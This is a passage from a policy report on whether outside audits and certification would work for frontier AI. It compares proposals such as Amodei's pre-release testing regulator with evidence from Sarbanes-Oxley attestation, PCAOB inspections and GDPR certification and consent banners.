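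Anthropic took a middle position in 2024. It expected some form of third-party testing to become law eventually, but thought nobody yet knew what standards to apply, and proposed prototyping a testing regime and collecting evidence to find out. That is probably the best reply to the objection that certification is premature, provided early auditors make only modest claims. Legislators can create a register of auditors and ban conflicts of interest at any time, but requiring companies to pay for an unreliable test won't make it reliable. Later audits will have to show how much the tests have improved.

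### A regulator with power to stop a release

By June 2026, Anthropic favored stricter regulation than before. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks had arrived and that transparency rules were no longer enough. He compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy and can kill many people if their makers are careless. His model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether a new aircraft design may enter service in the United States.

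Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would review their assessment and, if it found the risk unacceptable, could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

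The third party could be a government agency or a group of private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach, as Hadfield and Clark do. So he isn't arguing against private testers, and a compliance industry could develop under his plan as it could under theirs.

Amodei's plan differs from certification in what happens after the test. A tester might find that a new model gives a novice serious help in making a pathogen. In a voluntary scheme, the certifier can refuse a certificate, but the developer can still release the model and accept the loss of some customers, which leaves everyone else in danger. Under Amodei's plan, the tester would report the finding to a government that could keep the model off the market. This would work even if no customer cared about certificates.

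The evaluator's report would also be closer to a critical review than to a certificate with a pass mark. Under the framework that Anthropic published with the essay, as summarised by the California Assembly committee, an evaluator gets access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. The evaluator then says in a published review whether the report's analysis is rigorous and which parts it disagrees with. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer for money.

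Similarly, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, called for mandatory vetting to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough for the public. Developers have considered a weaker version. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that such proposals assume industry funding, which raises questions about conflicts of interest. The body could have the power to block a release and still depend on the developers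 for its funding.

The case for state power is strongest where the damage would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Buyers mostly use certificates to protect themselves, so their demand is weakest for certification against the catastrophic risks Amodei has in mind.

Defenders of a certification market can reply that the FAA is an awkward model, since its power to block an aircraft didn't keep the Boeing 737 MAX out of service. An AI regulator would also need outside testers and might lack the staff to check their work. The power to block a release helps only if someone gives the regulator the right information in time.

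In *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, Rep. Sam Liccardo argues that traditional regulation won't contain AI's risks. Developers can't predict or explain everything their models do, which limits what testing can establish. This is a problem for certifiers as well as regulators, though it may be worse for regulators. A certifier can attach caveats to an uncertain result, but an agency has to allow or forbid the release and may have to defend its decision in court.

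Officials could also abuse a veto. Amodei would limit it to his four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But Broadband Breakfast reports CDT's concern that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Under Amodei's limit, a hiring program that discriminates against older applicants wouldn't come before the regulator, so even a government that adopted his plan might want ordinary audits for products like this.

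### Costs, incumbents and rules that outlast their purpose

The last objection is that although audits may do some good, their cost weighs most heavily on small companies. A large part of that cost is fixed, because the auditor has to learn how the company and its systems work whatever the company's size. The cheapest audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost up to $600,000, which is 0.12 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 12 percent for a start-up with $5 million.

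A large company may therefore welcome a rule that it can easily afford and its smaller rivals can't. According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT warned of these "regulatory moats" and of capture, in which an industry gains control over the people meant to check it. Desai concedes that if small firms can't afford assurance, part of the industry will go without it. She thinks requirements should depend on risk.

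Compliance costs rise when governments write rules separately. The trade association TechNet opposed SB 813 partly because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar but distinct schemes, each with its own idea of best practice. California was also negotiating audit requirements in two other bills. A company could have to prepare several sets of evidence about the same model, with no obvious gain in safety from the second or third. The duplication is real, although TechNet has reason to stress the costs because its members would pay them.

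Some of the evidence that a compliance regime can outlive its usefulness comes from an AI developer. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly seen this problem in voluntary frameworks such as its Responsible Scaling Policy. He warns that when a company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 percent of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Such a list is much harder to change in a statute than in a company's own policy.

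An audit industry also makes requirements harder to change. Firms train staff and sell services around particular requirements, so they lose money if those requirements are removed. The accounting firms lobbying against the SEC's proposal could lose money this way.

Supporters have fairly good answers on cost. Legislators can exempt small developers. Illinois, for example, requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 813 would reserve one commission seat for an AI business with fewer than 100 workers. Amendments to the bill would have the commission follow existing standards where practicable and accept reports prepared for similar rules elsewhere. The medical device programme, in which five countries accept one audit, is a precedent for reusing reports this way.

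Even if the law exempts start-ups, however, they will need a certificate if hospitals and banks come to expect one from every AI supplier. This problem is worse for ISO certification than for Sarbanes-Oxley, because a legislature can raise the exemption threshold in its own law but has little control over what thousands of purchasing departments require.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued in favour of SB 813 that a standing commission could update technical standards faster than a legislature. That would address Amodei's worry about rigid rules, if the commission keeps up. Legislators were already worried about how it would do so before it existed. The original bill required the commission to review its standards at least once a year, and the California Assembly committee proposed changing this to "regularly" so that the commission wouldn't be constantly reviewing a growing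 body of its own work.

### The factual questions that divide the two sides

Both sides mostly agree that a market will form if a law or enough large buyers insist on audits. Some of what remains is a difference of values, such as how much innovation a country should give up for safety. These questions, though, have answers that evidence could supply:

- When auditors in finance, privacy or quality management found serious problems, did companies change what they did, or mainly what they documented?
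- Can public supervision keep an auditor strict when the company under examination chooses and pays it?
- Can existing tests support a pass or fail judgement on a dangerous ability, and for how long does the result hold after the developer changes the model?
- Do standards and competent auditors appear once a law creates demand for them, or does early demand fix poor methods in place?
- Can a bad audit report stop a dangerous release when the state has no power to block it?
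- Do audit requirements drive small firms out of a market, and do authorities drop requirements that turn out to be useless?

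## Sarbanes-Oxley: an audit industry made by law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the closest precedent for a compulsory AI audit. It requires thousands of companies to pay an outside auditor to examine them every year, and it set up a body to inspect the auditors. Lawmakers later exempted many smaller companies, which let economists compare companies that had to buy the audit with similar ones that didn't.

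### From two bankruptcies to a yearly audit

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it controlled. WorldCom, a telephone company, followed in July 2002 after recording billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts of both. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within a week of WorldCom's bankruptcy filing.

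US law had required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Sarbanes-Oxley added a check on the process that produces those accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess every year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. A typical control bars the employee who enters a new supplier into the payment system from also approving payments to it. Managers can't call the controls effective if they find a "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error will go uncaught. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and attest to management's assessment.

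The auditor's opinion under 404(b) covers the controls at the end of the financial year and is separate from the opinion on the accounts. A company with weak controls may still publish accurate figures, and executives can override good controls. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a survey in which fraud examiners blamed a lack of controls for 32 percent of frauds and the override of existing controls for 19 percent.

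Larger companies had to comply from 2004, two years after the Act passed. Accounting firms could meet the demand because they already had shared accounting rules and licensed staff who visited these clients every year. Professional associations had published a framework for judging internal controls in 1992, and large banks had needed a similar attestation since the early 1990s. The Act therefore mostly expanded an existing service. AI auditors would start without these advantages, so a similar law for AI would probably take longer to produce competent audits.

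The Act also ended the profession's self-regulation, under which accounting firms had reviewed one another. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit whose members, rules and budget need the SEC's approval. Only firms registered with the PCAOB may audit listed companies. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and can punish them. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies.

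The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, question the staff and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. It keeps criticisms of the firm's wider quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

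Small companies complained about the cost from the start. The SEC repeatedly postponed the attestation requirement for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, known as public float, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. In 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC added an exemption for companies with little revenue. All of them must still carry out management's own assessment and have their accounts audited. These were the rules in June 2025:

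| Public float | Annual revenue | Outside attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | Any | Exempt |
| $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | Exempt |
| $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million or more | Required, unless newly listed |
| $700 million or more | Any | Required |

### What it costs

Nobody knows exactly what attestation costs, because auditors examine the controls and the accounts together and charge a single fee. GAO therefore estimated the cost from the rise in fees at companies that had lost their exemption. It identified 539 companies that lost the exemption between 2020 and 2022, picked 102 at random and found fee data for 98. The median increase was $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption. Fees also rose by a median of $80,000 the year before, when some companies paid their auditor for a practice run, and by a median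 of $47,000 the year after.

Companies often lose the exemption because they are growing, and growing companies pay higher audit fees anyway. GAO tried to separate the two effects with a regression on the 96 companies that reported revenue. In simplified form it was:

log(fee) = α + β log(revenue) + Ω(status) + year effect + error

Status is 1 in years when the company needs an attestation (non-exempt years) and 0 in exempt years. β measures how fees rise with revenue, the year effect accounts for changes that affected every company at once, and Ω measures the remaining difference in fees between exempt and non-exempt years. Fees were an estimated 19 percent higher in non-exempt years. Every company in the sample had been both exempt and non-exempt, so this is not a comparison of large companies with small ones. GAO cautions that the sample doesn't represent all US companies. The estimate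 could also include other costs that arise as a company matures.

Audit fees are only part of the cost of complying with section 404. In a survey covering roughly 2007 and 2008, which GAO cites, companies reported average yearly costs of $676,000 for the auditor, $434,000 for their own staff, $208,000 for outside consultants and $83,000 for everything else. So the law also created work for people who prepare companies for the audit, and that work cost about as much as the audit itself.

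Larger companies pay more in total but less relative to their assets. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fee to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

Costs fell after 2007, when the PCAOB let auditors drop procedures it considered unnecessary, but later rose again at some companies. A member of one company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its auditor, told GAO that the hours spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands, but PCAOB officials replied that the standard hadn't changed since 2007. Both could be right, since auditors who expect an inspector to criticise them may test and document far more under the same standard. A strict overseer of AI auditors would probably raise the price of AI audits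 in the same way.

### What the audits bought

An obvious test of attestation is whether companies that have one correct their accounts less often. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, reproduced by GAO, are inconclusive. In an average year, 2.5 percent of small exempt companies corrected a material error, compared with 2.7 percent of the medium-sized companies that needed an attestation. The rate was 1.5 percent for the largest companies and 4 percent for newly listed exempt ones. These groups differ in size and age as well as audit requirements, so the figures don't isolate the effect of attestation. Corrections are also an ambiguous measure, because a better auditor may find errors that a worse one would miss.

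*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) uses the $75 million public float threshold to get around this problem. For several years, only US companies above it had to comply with all of section 404. A company with $74 million of public float is much like one with $76 million, and the same economy and post-Enron nervousness affect both. If their audit fees or reported profits diverge once the rule applies to only one of them, the rule is the most likely cause.

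Suppose, with invented numbers, that audit fees rise in the first year from $300,000 to $360,000 at companies just below the line, and from $310,000 to $610,000 at the larger companies just above it. The smaller companies didn't have to comply with section 404, but their fees still rose by $60,000. Subtracting that from the $300,000 rise at the larger companies gives $240,000, which is a better estimate of section 404's effect than the full $300,000 from a simple before-and-after comparison. The same subtraction works for profits or share prices.

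Both parts of section 404 took effect together at the $75 million threshold, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the auditor's work from that of management's. Iliev also compared foreign companies on either side of a $700 million float threshold. Those below it could delay the auditor's attestation, so this second comparison helps isolate the effect of 404(b).

He found that section 404 made companies report earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but also imposed costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies. Investors apparently thought the more cautious accounts were worth less than they cost. The finding applies to companies near the thresholds in the first years, before the PCAOB simplified the standard, and is weak evidence about a company worth $50 billion. Zhang (2007), which the SEC cites, found that when the SEC postponed the requirement,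 very small companies that got a longer delay gained 1.3 percent in value relative to those that got a shorter one. There was no significant difference among larger companies.

The method is unreliable if companies choose which side of the threshold to be on. Researchers found that some kept their float below $75 million by investing less, paying out more cash and releasing more bad news. A company near the threshold could also borrow instead of issuing shares. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) links this choice to the fixed costs of compliance. Economists can reduce the problem by grouping companies by the float they had before anyone knew about the threshold. If lawmakers exempt small AI developers, some will probably stay small to keep the exemption.

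Exemption also has costs. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that lower operating performance cost those that left weak controls unrepaired $719 million. They also found that companies' failure to disclose the weaknesses delayed $935 million in market value declines.

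The two losses shouldn't simply be added together, because a late fall in the share price mostly moves money from people who bought too early to those who sold to them, whereas poor performance makes the company less valuable. Even without the $935 million, the estimated loss is nearly twice the saving. The loss estimate is less certain than the saving because it depends on identifying companies that wrongly reported sound controls. The losses fell on a minority of companies, while every exempt company saved a fee, which may explain why exemption is popular with managers.

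*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, compared companies just below the 2020 exemption's revenue threshold with companies just above it, before and after the change. It found no decline in the quality of controls or accounts. Both this result and the earlier one may be right. Many companies exempted in 2020 had already built their controls while auditors were checking them, and the SEC thought that low-revenue companies were less likely to make some errors, such as recording revenue wrongly. Controls could also weaken slowly, after the period studied.

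Some of the benefit usually credited to auditors may come from requiring companies to assess their own controls. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* studied companies worth less than $150 million. When the smallest had to start assessing their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell more than that of somewhat larger companies already under section 404. The larger companies may have made their easiest improvements earlier, so this doesn't prove that self-assessment works as well as an audit.

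Investors need to know how much to trust the auditor's opinion. A 2023 study by Radu and Zanella, described by GAO, compared 53 companies that later corrected their accounts with 53 whose accounts were sound. Auditors had given an adverse opinion on controls at 34 percent of the companies that corrected their accounts, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before, compared with about 6 percent of the others.

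If 20 of 1,000 companies will later correct their accounts, those rates mean that 7 of the 20 would get an adverse opinion, as would about 55 of the other 980. A company with an adverse opinion would then have about an 11 percent chance of a later correction, compared with 2 percent for companies in general. A clean opinion would lower the chance only to 1.4 percent. Clean opinions, which most companies get, are therefore much less informative than adverse ones.

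Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act. They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, that direct costs had been substantial but had fallen, and that the evidence tying the improvement to the Act was weak. They couldn't tell whether the Act had made society better off overall. Later studies give clearer evidence about small companies, but they can't settle the question for large ones, because all large US companies had the audit, which left no comparison group.

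### Whether inspections improve audits

There is better evidence that PCAOB inspections change what auditors do than that the Act was worth its cost. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, followed audit firms over time as inspectors found more or fewer faults in their audits of internal controls. After inspectors found more faults, the firms issued more adverse opinions and charged higher fees. They issued more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were in fact misstated, so they weren't just becoming stricter with all clients.

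Some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors into the country, so researchers can compare foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, made this comparison for foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses and more often warned that a client might not survive, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The possibility of an inspection seems to have affected the auditors' work.

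Inspections also pushed some weak auditors out of the market. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Act. The firms that left were on average worse than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter auditors.

*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results for the six largest firms. Inspectors could be finding fewer faults because audits improved, but also because they became more lenient or chose easier audits to inspect. The academic studies are more convincing because they examine clients' accounts and what auditors told investors, as well as the inspection results.

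This is encouraging for the idea of a public overseer for AI auditors. But PCAOB inspectors can compare an auditor's work with a detailed standard and, when a company corrects its accounts, look back at what the auditor missed. Inspectors of AI audits could do much less of either.

### Four firms

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, dominate the market for auditing large companies. *Audits of Public Companies*, a 2008 GAO report, found that these firms audited 98 percent of the roughly 1,500 US listed companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Smaller companies had a much wider choice of auditor.

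The Act didn't create this concentration. Mergers had reduced eight large firms to five by 1998, and Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four. But registration and inspection add fixed costs, which a large firm can spread over more clients. The main obstacle to new competitors is that a multinational company needs an auditor with specialists in dozens of countries, and a small firm can't afford to build that network before it has such clients.

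When four firms supply audits, a company may have fewer than four to choose from. If a bank uses one firm as its auditor and has hired another to design its accounting systems, independence rules bar the second from auditing it, so the bank has only two alternatives to its current auditor. In GAO's survey, 82 percent of the largest companies said they could realistically choose among three firms or fewer. GAO still saw no need for immediate action, because it hadn't found clear evidence that concentration was raising fees.

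The more serious problem is that the PCAOB's threat to close a Big Four firm isn't very credible. The regulator can fine a firm and bar individual partners, but after Andersen's collapse, closing another large firm would leave three, and thousands of companies would need a new auditor at once. Clark and Hadfield drew the same lesson from credit rating agencies.

### The push to shrink it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans in June 2026 to overhaul how it inspects firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board was preparing to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB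 reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

The PCAOB has also reopened its 2024 standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. The original required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop this and other requirements. The SEC approved an amended standard on November 2, and it takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

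The larger threat to the audit market is the SEC's May 2026 proposal to narrow section 404(b). Only companies with at least $2 billion of public float and five years as a reporting company would still need the attestation. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60 percent of those now covered. The reported loss of $400 million in fees for accounting firms would be about $250,000 per exempt company, close to GAO's estimate of the cost that attestation adds.

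The SEC accepts that attestation makes accounts more reliable and that investors would lose some of this benefit. It argues that the savings would outweigh the loss and that lower costs would persuade more companies to go public and stay public. The number of US listed companies has roughly halved since 1996, but the decline began six years before Sarbanes-Oxley. GAO couldn't determine whether the 2012 exemption had led to any additional listings, because Congress relaxed several other rules at the same time and market conditions also changed.

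Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the proposal, supports simpler rules but objects that many of the newly exempt companies aren't small. The five-year condition would exempt GE Vernova, a spun-off energy equipment company with a public float of $144 billion, and Reddit, with $21 billion. Both already provide an attestation. The product certifier UL Solutions would also be exempt. He also disputes the argument about listings, citing studies that attribute the shortage of small new listings mainly to investors' preferences and the advantages of belonging to a larger company.

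The professions that do the work are defending it. Cohn (2026) reported in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* that the Institute of Internal Auditors wants the SEC to reject a separate New York Stock Exchange proposal to give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department. Such lobbying didn't prevent the exemptions of 2010, 2012 and 2020, so the critics' fear that an audit industry makes its own rules permanent has only partly come true here.

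Exempt companies may still buy an attestation if they think investors will value it, but less than six percent did in 2024, according to the SEC. The SEC takes this as a sign that most managers think the audit costs more than it is worth to them, though it concedes that they may ignore benefits to people outside the company, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole. If the SEC adopts its proposal and the newly exempt companies behave like those already exempt, about 1,500 of the 1,596 will stop buying the audit.

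## GDPR: a compliance industry with little certification

Sarbanes-Oxley created a market by requiring companies to buy an outside opinion. The GDPR imposes a long list of duties, backed by fines, but doesn't require an outside opinion and leaves organisations to work out how to comply. They have spent heavily on staff, lawyers and software, but few have had their compliance certified, although the law sets out a detailed system for doing so.

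### The duties and who sold the help

The GDPR covers almost every organisation in the EU that handles personal data, and many elsewhere that sell to people in the EU or track them. A "controller" decides why and how to use the data. A "processor", such as a payroll service, handles data on a controller's behalf. Much of the compliance work comes from five duties:

| Duty | When it applies | Who sells help |
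|---|---|---|
| Appoint a data protection officer | Public bodies; organisations whose core business involves monitoring people, or using sensitive data about them, on a large scale | Training firms, recruiters, outsourced officers |
| Keep records of data processing | Most organisations; those with fewer than 250 staff are exempt only for occasional, low-risk processing | Consultants, data-mapping software firms |
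| Assess the impact on people | Before processing that is likely to put their rights at high risk | Lawyers, consultants, software firms |
| Report data breaches | To the regulator within 72 hours, unless harm is unlikely; also to the people affected if the risk to them is high | Lawyers, security firms |
| Get valid consent | Whenever the organisation relies on consent to use the data | Providers of consent banners |

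Regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on consent. The limits are half as high for the other four duties.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which trains people for this work, predicted in 2016 that GDPR would require 75,000 data protection officers worldwide. In 2019 it estimated that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered one. That isn't the same as 500,000 new jobs, because one officer can serve several organisations, many do the job part-time, and Germany had required such officers since the 1970s. Even so, the prediction seems to have been far too low.

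Software firms also did well. The IAPP's directory of privacy technology listed 44 vendors in 2017 and more than 300 by 2021. Investors valued one of them, OneTrust, at $5.3 billion that year, although it also sold products for other countries' privacy laws. *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2020) found that popular websites' use of outside consent-banner providers doubled between June 2018 and June 2019, and again by June 2020.

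Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole GDPR compliance industry. Before GDPR took effect, the IAPP and the accounting firm EY estimated that the world's 500 largest companies would spend $7.8 billion preparing for it, or about $16 million each. Both sell services to companies that worry about compliance.

### How a GDPR certificate works

Public authorities control certification under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR, but not under most ISO standards. A scheme's owner, often a certifier or consultancy, writes the criteria and submits them to a national data protection authority. Before approving a national scheme, the authority must get an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. If the EDPB itself approves the criteria, certificates issued under them count as a European Data Protection Seal, which is valid across the EU.

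The data protection authority can issue certificates itself or leave this to private certifiers. A private certifier needs accreditation from the authority, the national accreditation body or both, and each accreditation lasts at most five years. The certifier must meet ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and extra requirements set by the authority.

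An applicant chooses the data processing it wants certified and gives the certifier access to it. A certificate lasts up to three years and is renewable, according to Article 42 in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*. The certifier or the authority must withdraw it if the holder stops meeting the criteria.

A GDPR certificate doesn't change the holder's legal duties, so a regulator can still investigate and fine a certified company. But the regulator must take the certificate into account when deciding whether to fine the company and how much. The company can also use the certificate as evidence of compliance, though a judge or regulator doesn't have to find that evidence sufficient.

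A company's claim to be "GDPR certified" is usually wrong or at least too broad. Article 42 certificates cover particular processing operations, not everything a company does with personal data. A payroll provider could hold one for its online payroll service and still break the law in its marketing department. Some companies that use the phrase have only sent an employee on a course or hold an ISO certificate for information security or privacy management, neither of which is certification under Article 42.

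### Few schemes and no clear count of certificates

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. Luxembourg adopted the first national certification scheme, called CARPA, four years later, and the EDPB approved the first European seal, Europrivacy, in October 2022.

The EDPB's register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 items in 2026 but fewer schemes, because it includes requirements for accrediting certifiers and lists Europrivacy twice. *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map by the French regulator CNIL, shows 13 schemes as of January 2026. One was still in preparation, and two others certify the skills of data protection officers and the providers of GDPR training. The other ten certify data processing, some only in a narrow area such as cloud services or human resources.

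The number of certificates is harder to establish, because the EDPB's register lists schemes and not the companies certified under them. The Europrivacy scheme's *Happy New Year 2026* (2026) reported that "many more" certificates had been delivered in 2025 and that several certifiers had completed their accreditation. The scheme is probably growing, but these descriptions are too vague to measure the market.

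The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) reports businesses' complaints that few organisations use certification because schemes are slow and complicated to develop. It asks the authorities to set clearer timelines for approval. Codes of conduct, in which an industry writes detailed rules for its members, had a similar problem. Only two EU-wide and six national codes had been approved by then, and businesses blamed long delays and the need to set up an accredited monitoring body.

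Slow approval only partly explains why certification is rare. Companies also had little reason to press for faster approval. A certificate costs money, covers only part of the business and doesn't prevent a fine. Companies already had cheaper ways to reassure customers. For example, the Commission published standard contract terms between controllers and processors in 2021, and small companies in particular use them.

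The EDPB has since made certificates more useful to companies. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In April 2026, the EDPB's *Opinion 15/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026) approved a version of the seal as a legal tool for such transfers. A cloud company outside the area could get certified and make binding commitments to protect the data, which would give European customers a lawful way to send it data. A companion opinion approved updated criteria for the ordinary seal (Ravia and Hammer, *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance*, 2026). Companies already have other legal tools for transfers, including standard contract terms, so it isn't yet clear how many will pay for this one.

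### What the banners did

Consent banners are the most visible product of the compliance industry, and researchers can inspect them without a company's permission. EU law already required websites to ask before storing most tracking cookies on a visitor's device. The GDPR raised the standard for valid consent, which must be informed, freely given and expressed by a clear action.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent banners on 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom, all supplied by the five leading providers. It checked each design against three minimum conditions drawn from European law: consent had to be explicit, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 percent of the sites met all three. About a third counted actions short of clear agreement, such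 as continuing to browse, as consent, and half had no button for refusing everything.

The same paper also reports a field experiment on banner design with 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the banner's first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect is large enough to give websites that depend on targeted advertising a reason to hide the button. Those websites choose and pay the banner provider, much as a company chooses and pays its auditor.

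A cookie banner can also record consent that the visitor never gave. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined 1,426 European websites whose banners used an advertising industry standard for passing on visitors' choices. On 141 of them the banner registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and on 27 it stored consent even after the visitor had refused. An auditor who checked only that a website had a banner and kept a consent log would have passed these sites.

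Websites had adopted the standard to show that they were complying with the GDPR, but in 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined its owner, the trade association IAB Europe, €250,000 for GDPR breaches related to the standard.

### Symbolic compliance inside companies

For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives, and found a similar pattern in work the public can't see. He borrowed the idea of symbolic compliance from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Employers set up offices, policies and complaint procedures, and judges gradually accepted these as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly.

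Waldman argued that the same thing was happening with privacy. The GDPR uses broad terms, and companies increasingly left it to compliance staff and software vendors to decide what those terms require of a particular product. The staff and vendors tended to turn the law into tasks that software could automate and a manager could tick off. For instance, an impact assessment is meant to make a company reconsider a risky design, but it can become a form that an engineer fills in after the design is settled. The company can still show that form to a regulator.

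His interviews show how this happens but not how often, and he had no comparison group of companies not subject to the law. By contrast, in earlier research for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in five countries and found that some, especially in Germany and the United States, had real influence over business decisions. Those interviews predate the GDPR, and privacy officers may overrate their own influence. The two accounts are compatible if the result depends on how much authority the officer has. The European Commission found that data protection officers generally had the necessary skills and independence, but it heard complaints that some lacked resources or seniority and that some organisations failed to involve them properly.

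### Tracking, apps and large vendors

To study whether the GDPR changed how much data companies shared and with whom, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15 percent, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17 percent.

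Websites can send less data to outside vendors while the vendor market becomes more concentrated, if they mostly drop small vendors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three vendors hold 50, 30 and 20 of a market's 100 contracts. A common index of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, is then 0.38. If websites cancel 2 contracts with the largest vendor, 3 with the next and 10 with the smallest, the index rises to 0.43 and the largest vendor's share rises from 50% to about 56%.

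In the observed data, Google and Facebook gained the most share. The overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators had examined most closely. This suggests that websites used fewer vendors when they feared enforcement and added them back when it didn't come.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results for more than 110,000 websites, tracked from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Google lost business too, but less than its rivals, so its market share grew. Websites the law didn't cover also cut their use of vendors.

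The law may have done more lasting damage to small app developers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It attributed the departure of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and found that new releases fell by half. Many of the apps that left probably had few users, so the drop in new apps is more worrying. The paper estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. That estimate depends on a model of which apps would have succeeded and excludes any gains in privacy.

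These studies measure the effect of the whole law, and hardly any of the companies in them would have held a GDPR certificate. They support the critics' worry that compliance costs favour large firms, but they can't show what certification would have added.

### What the law achieved

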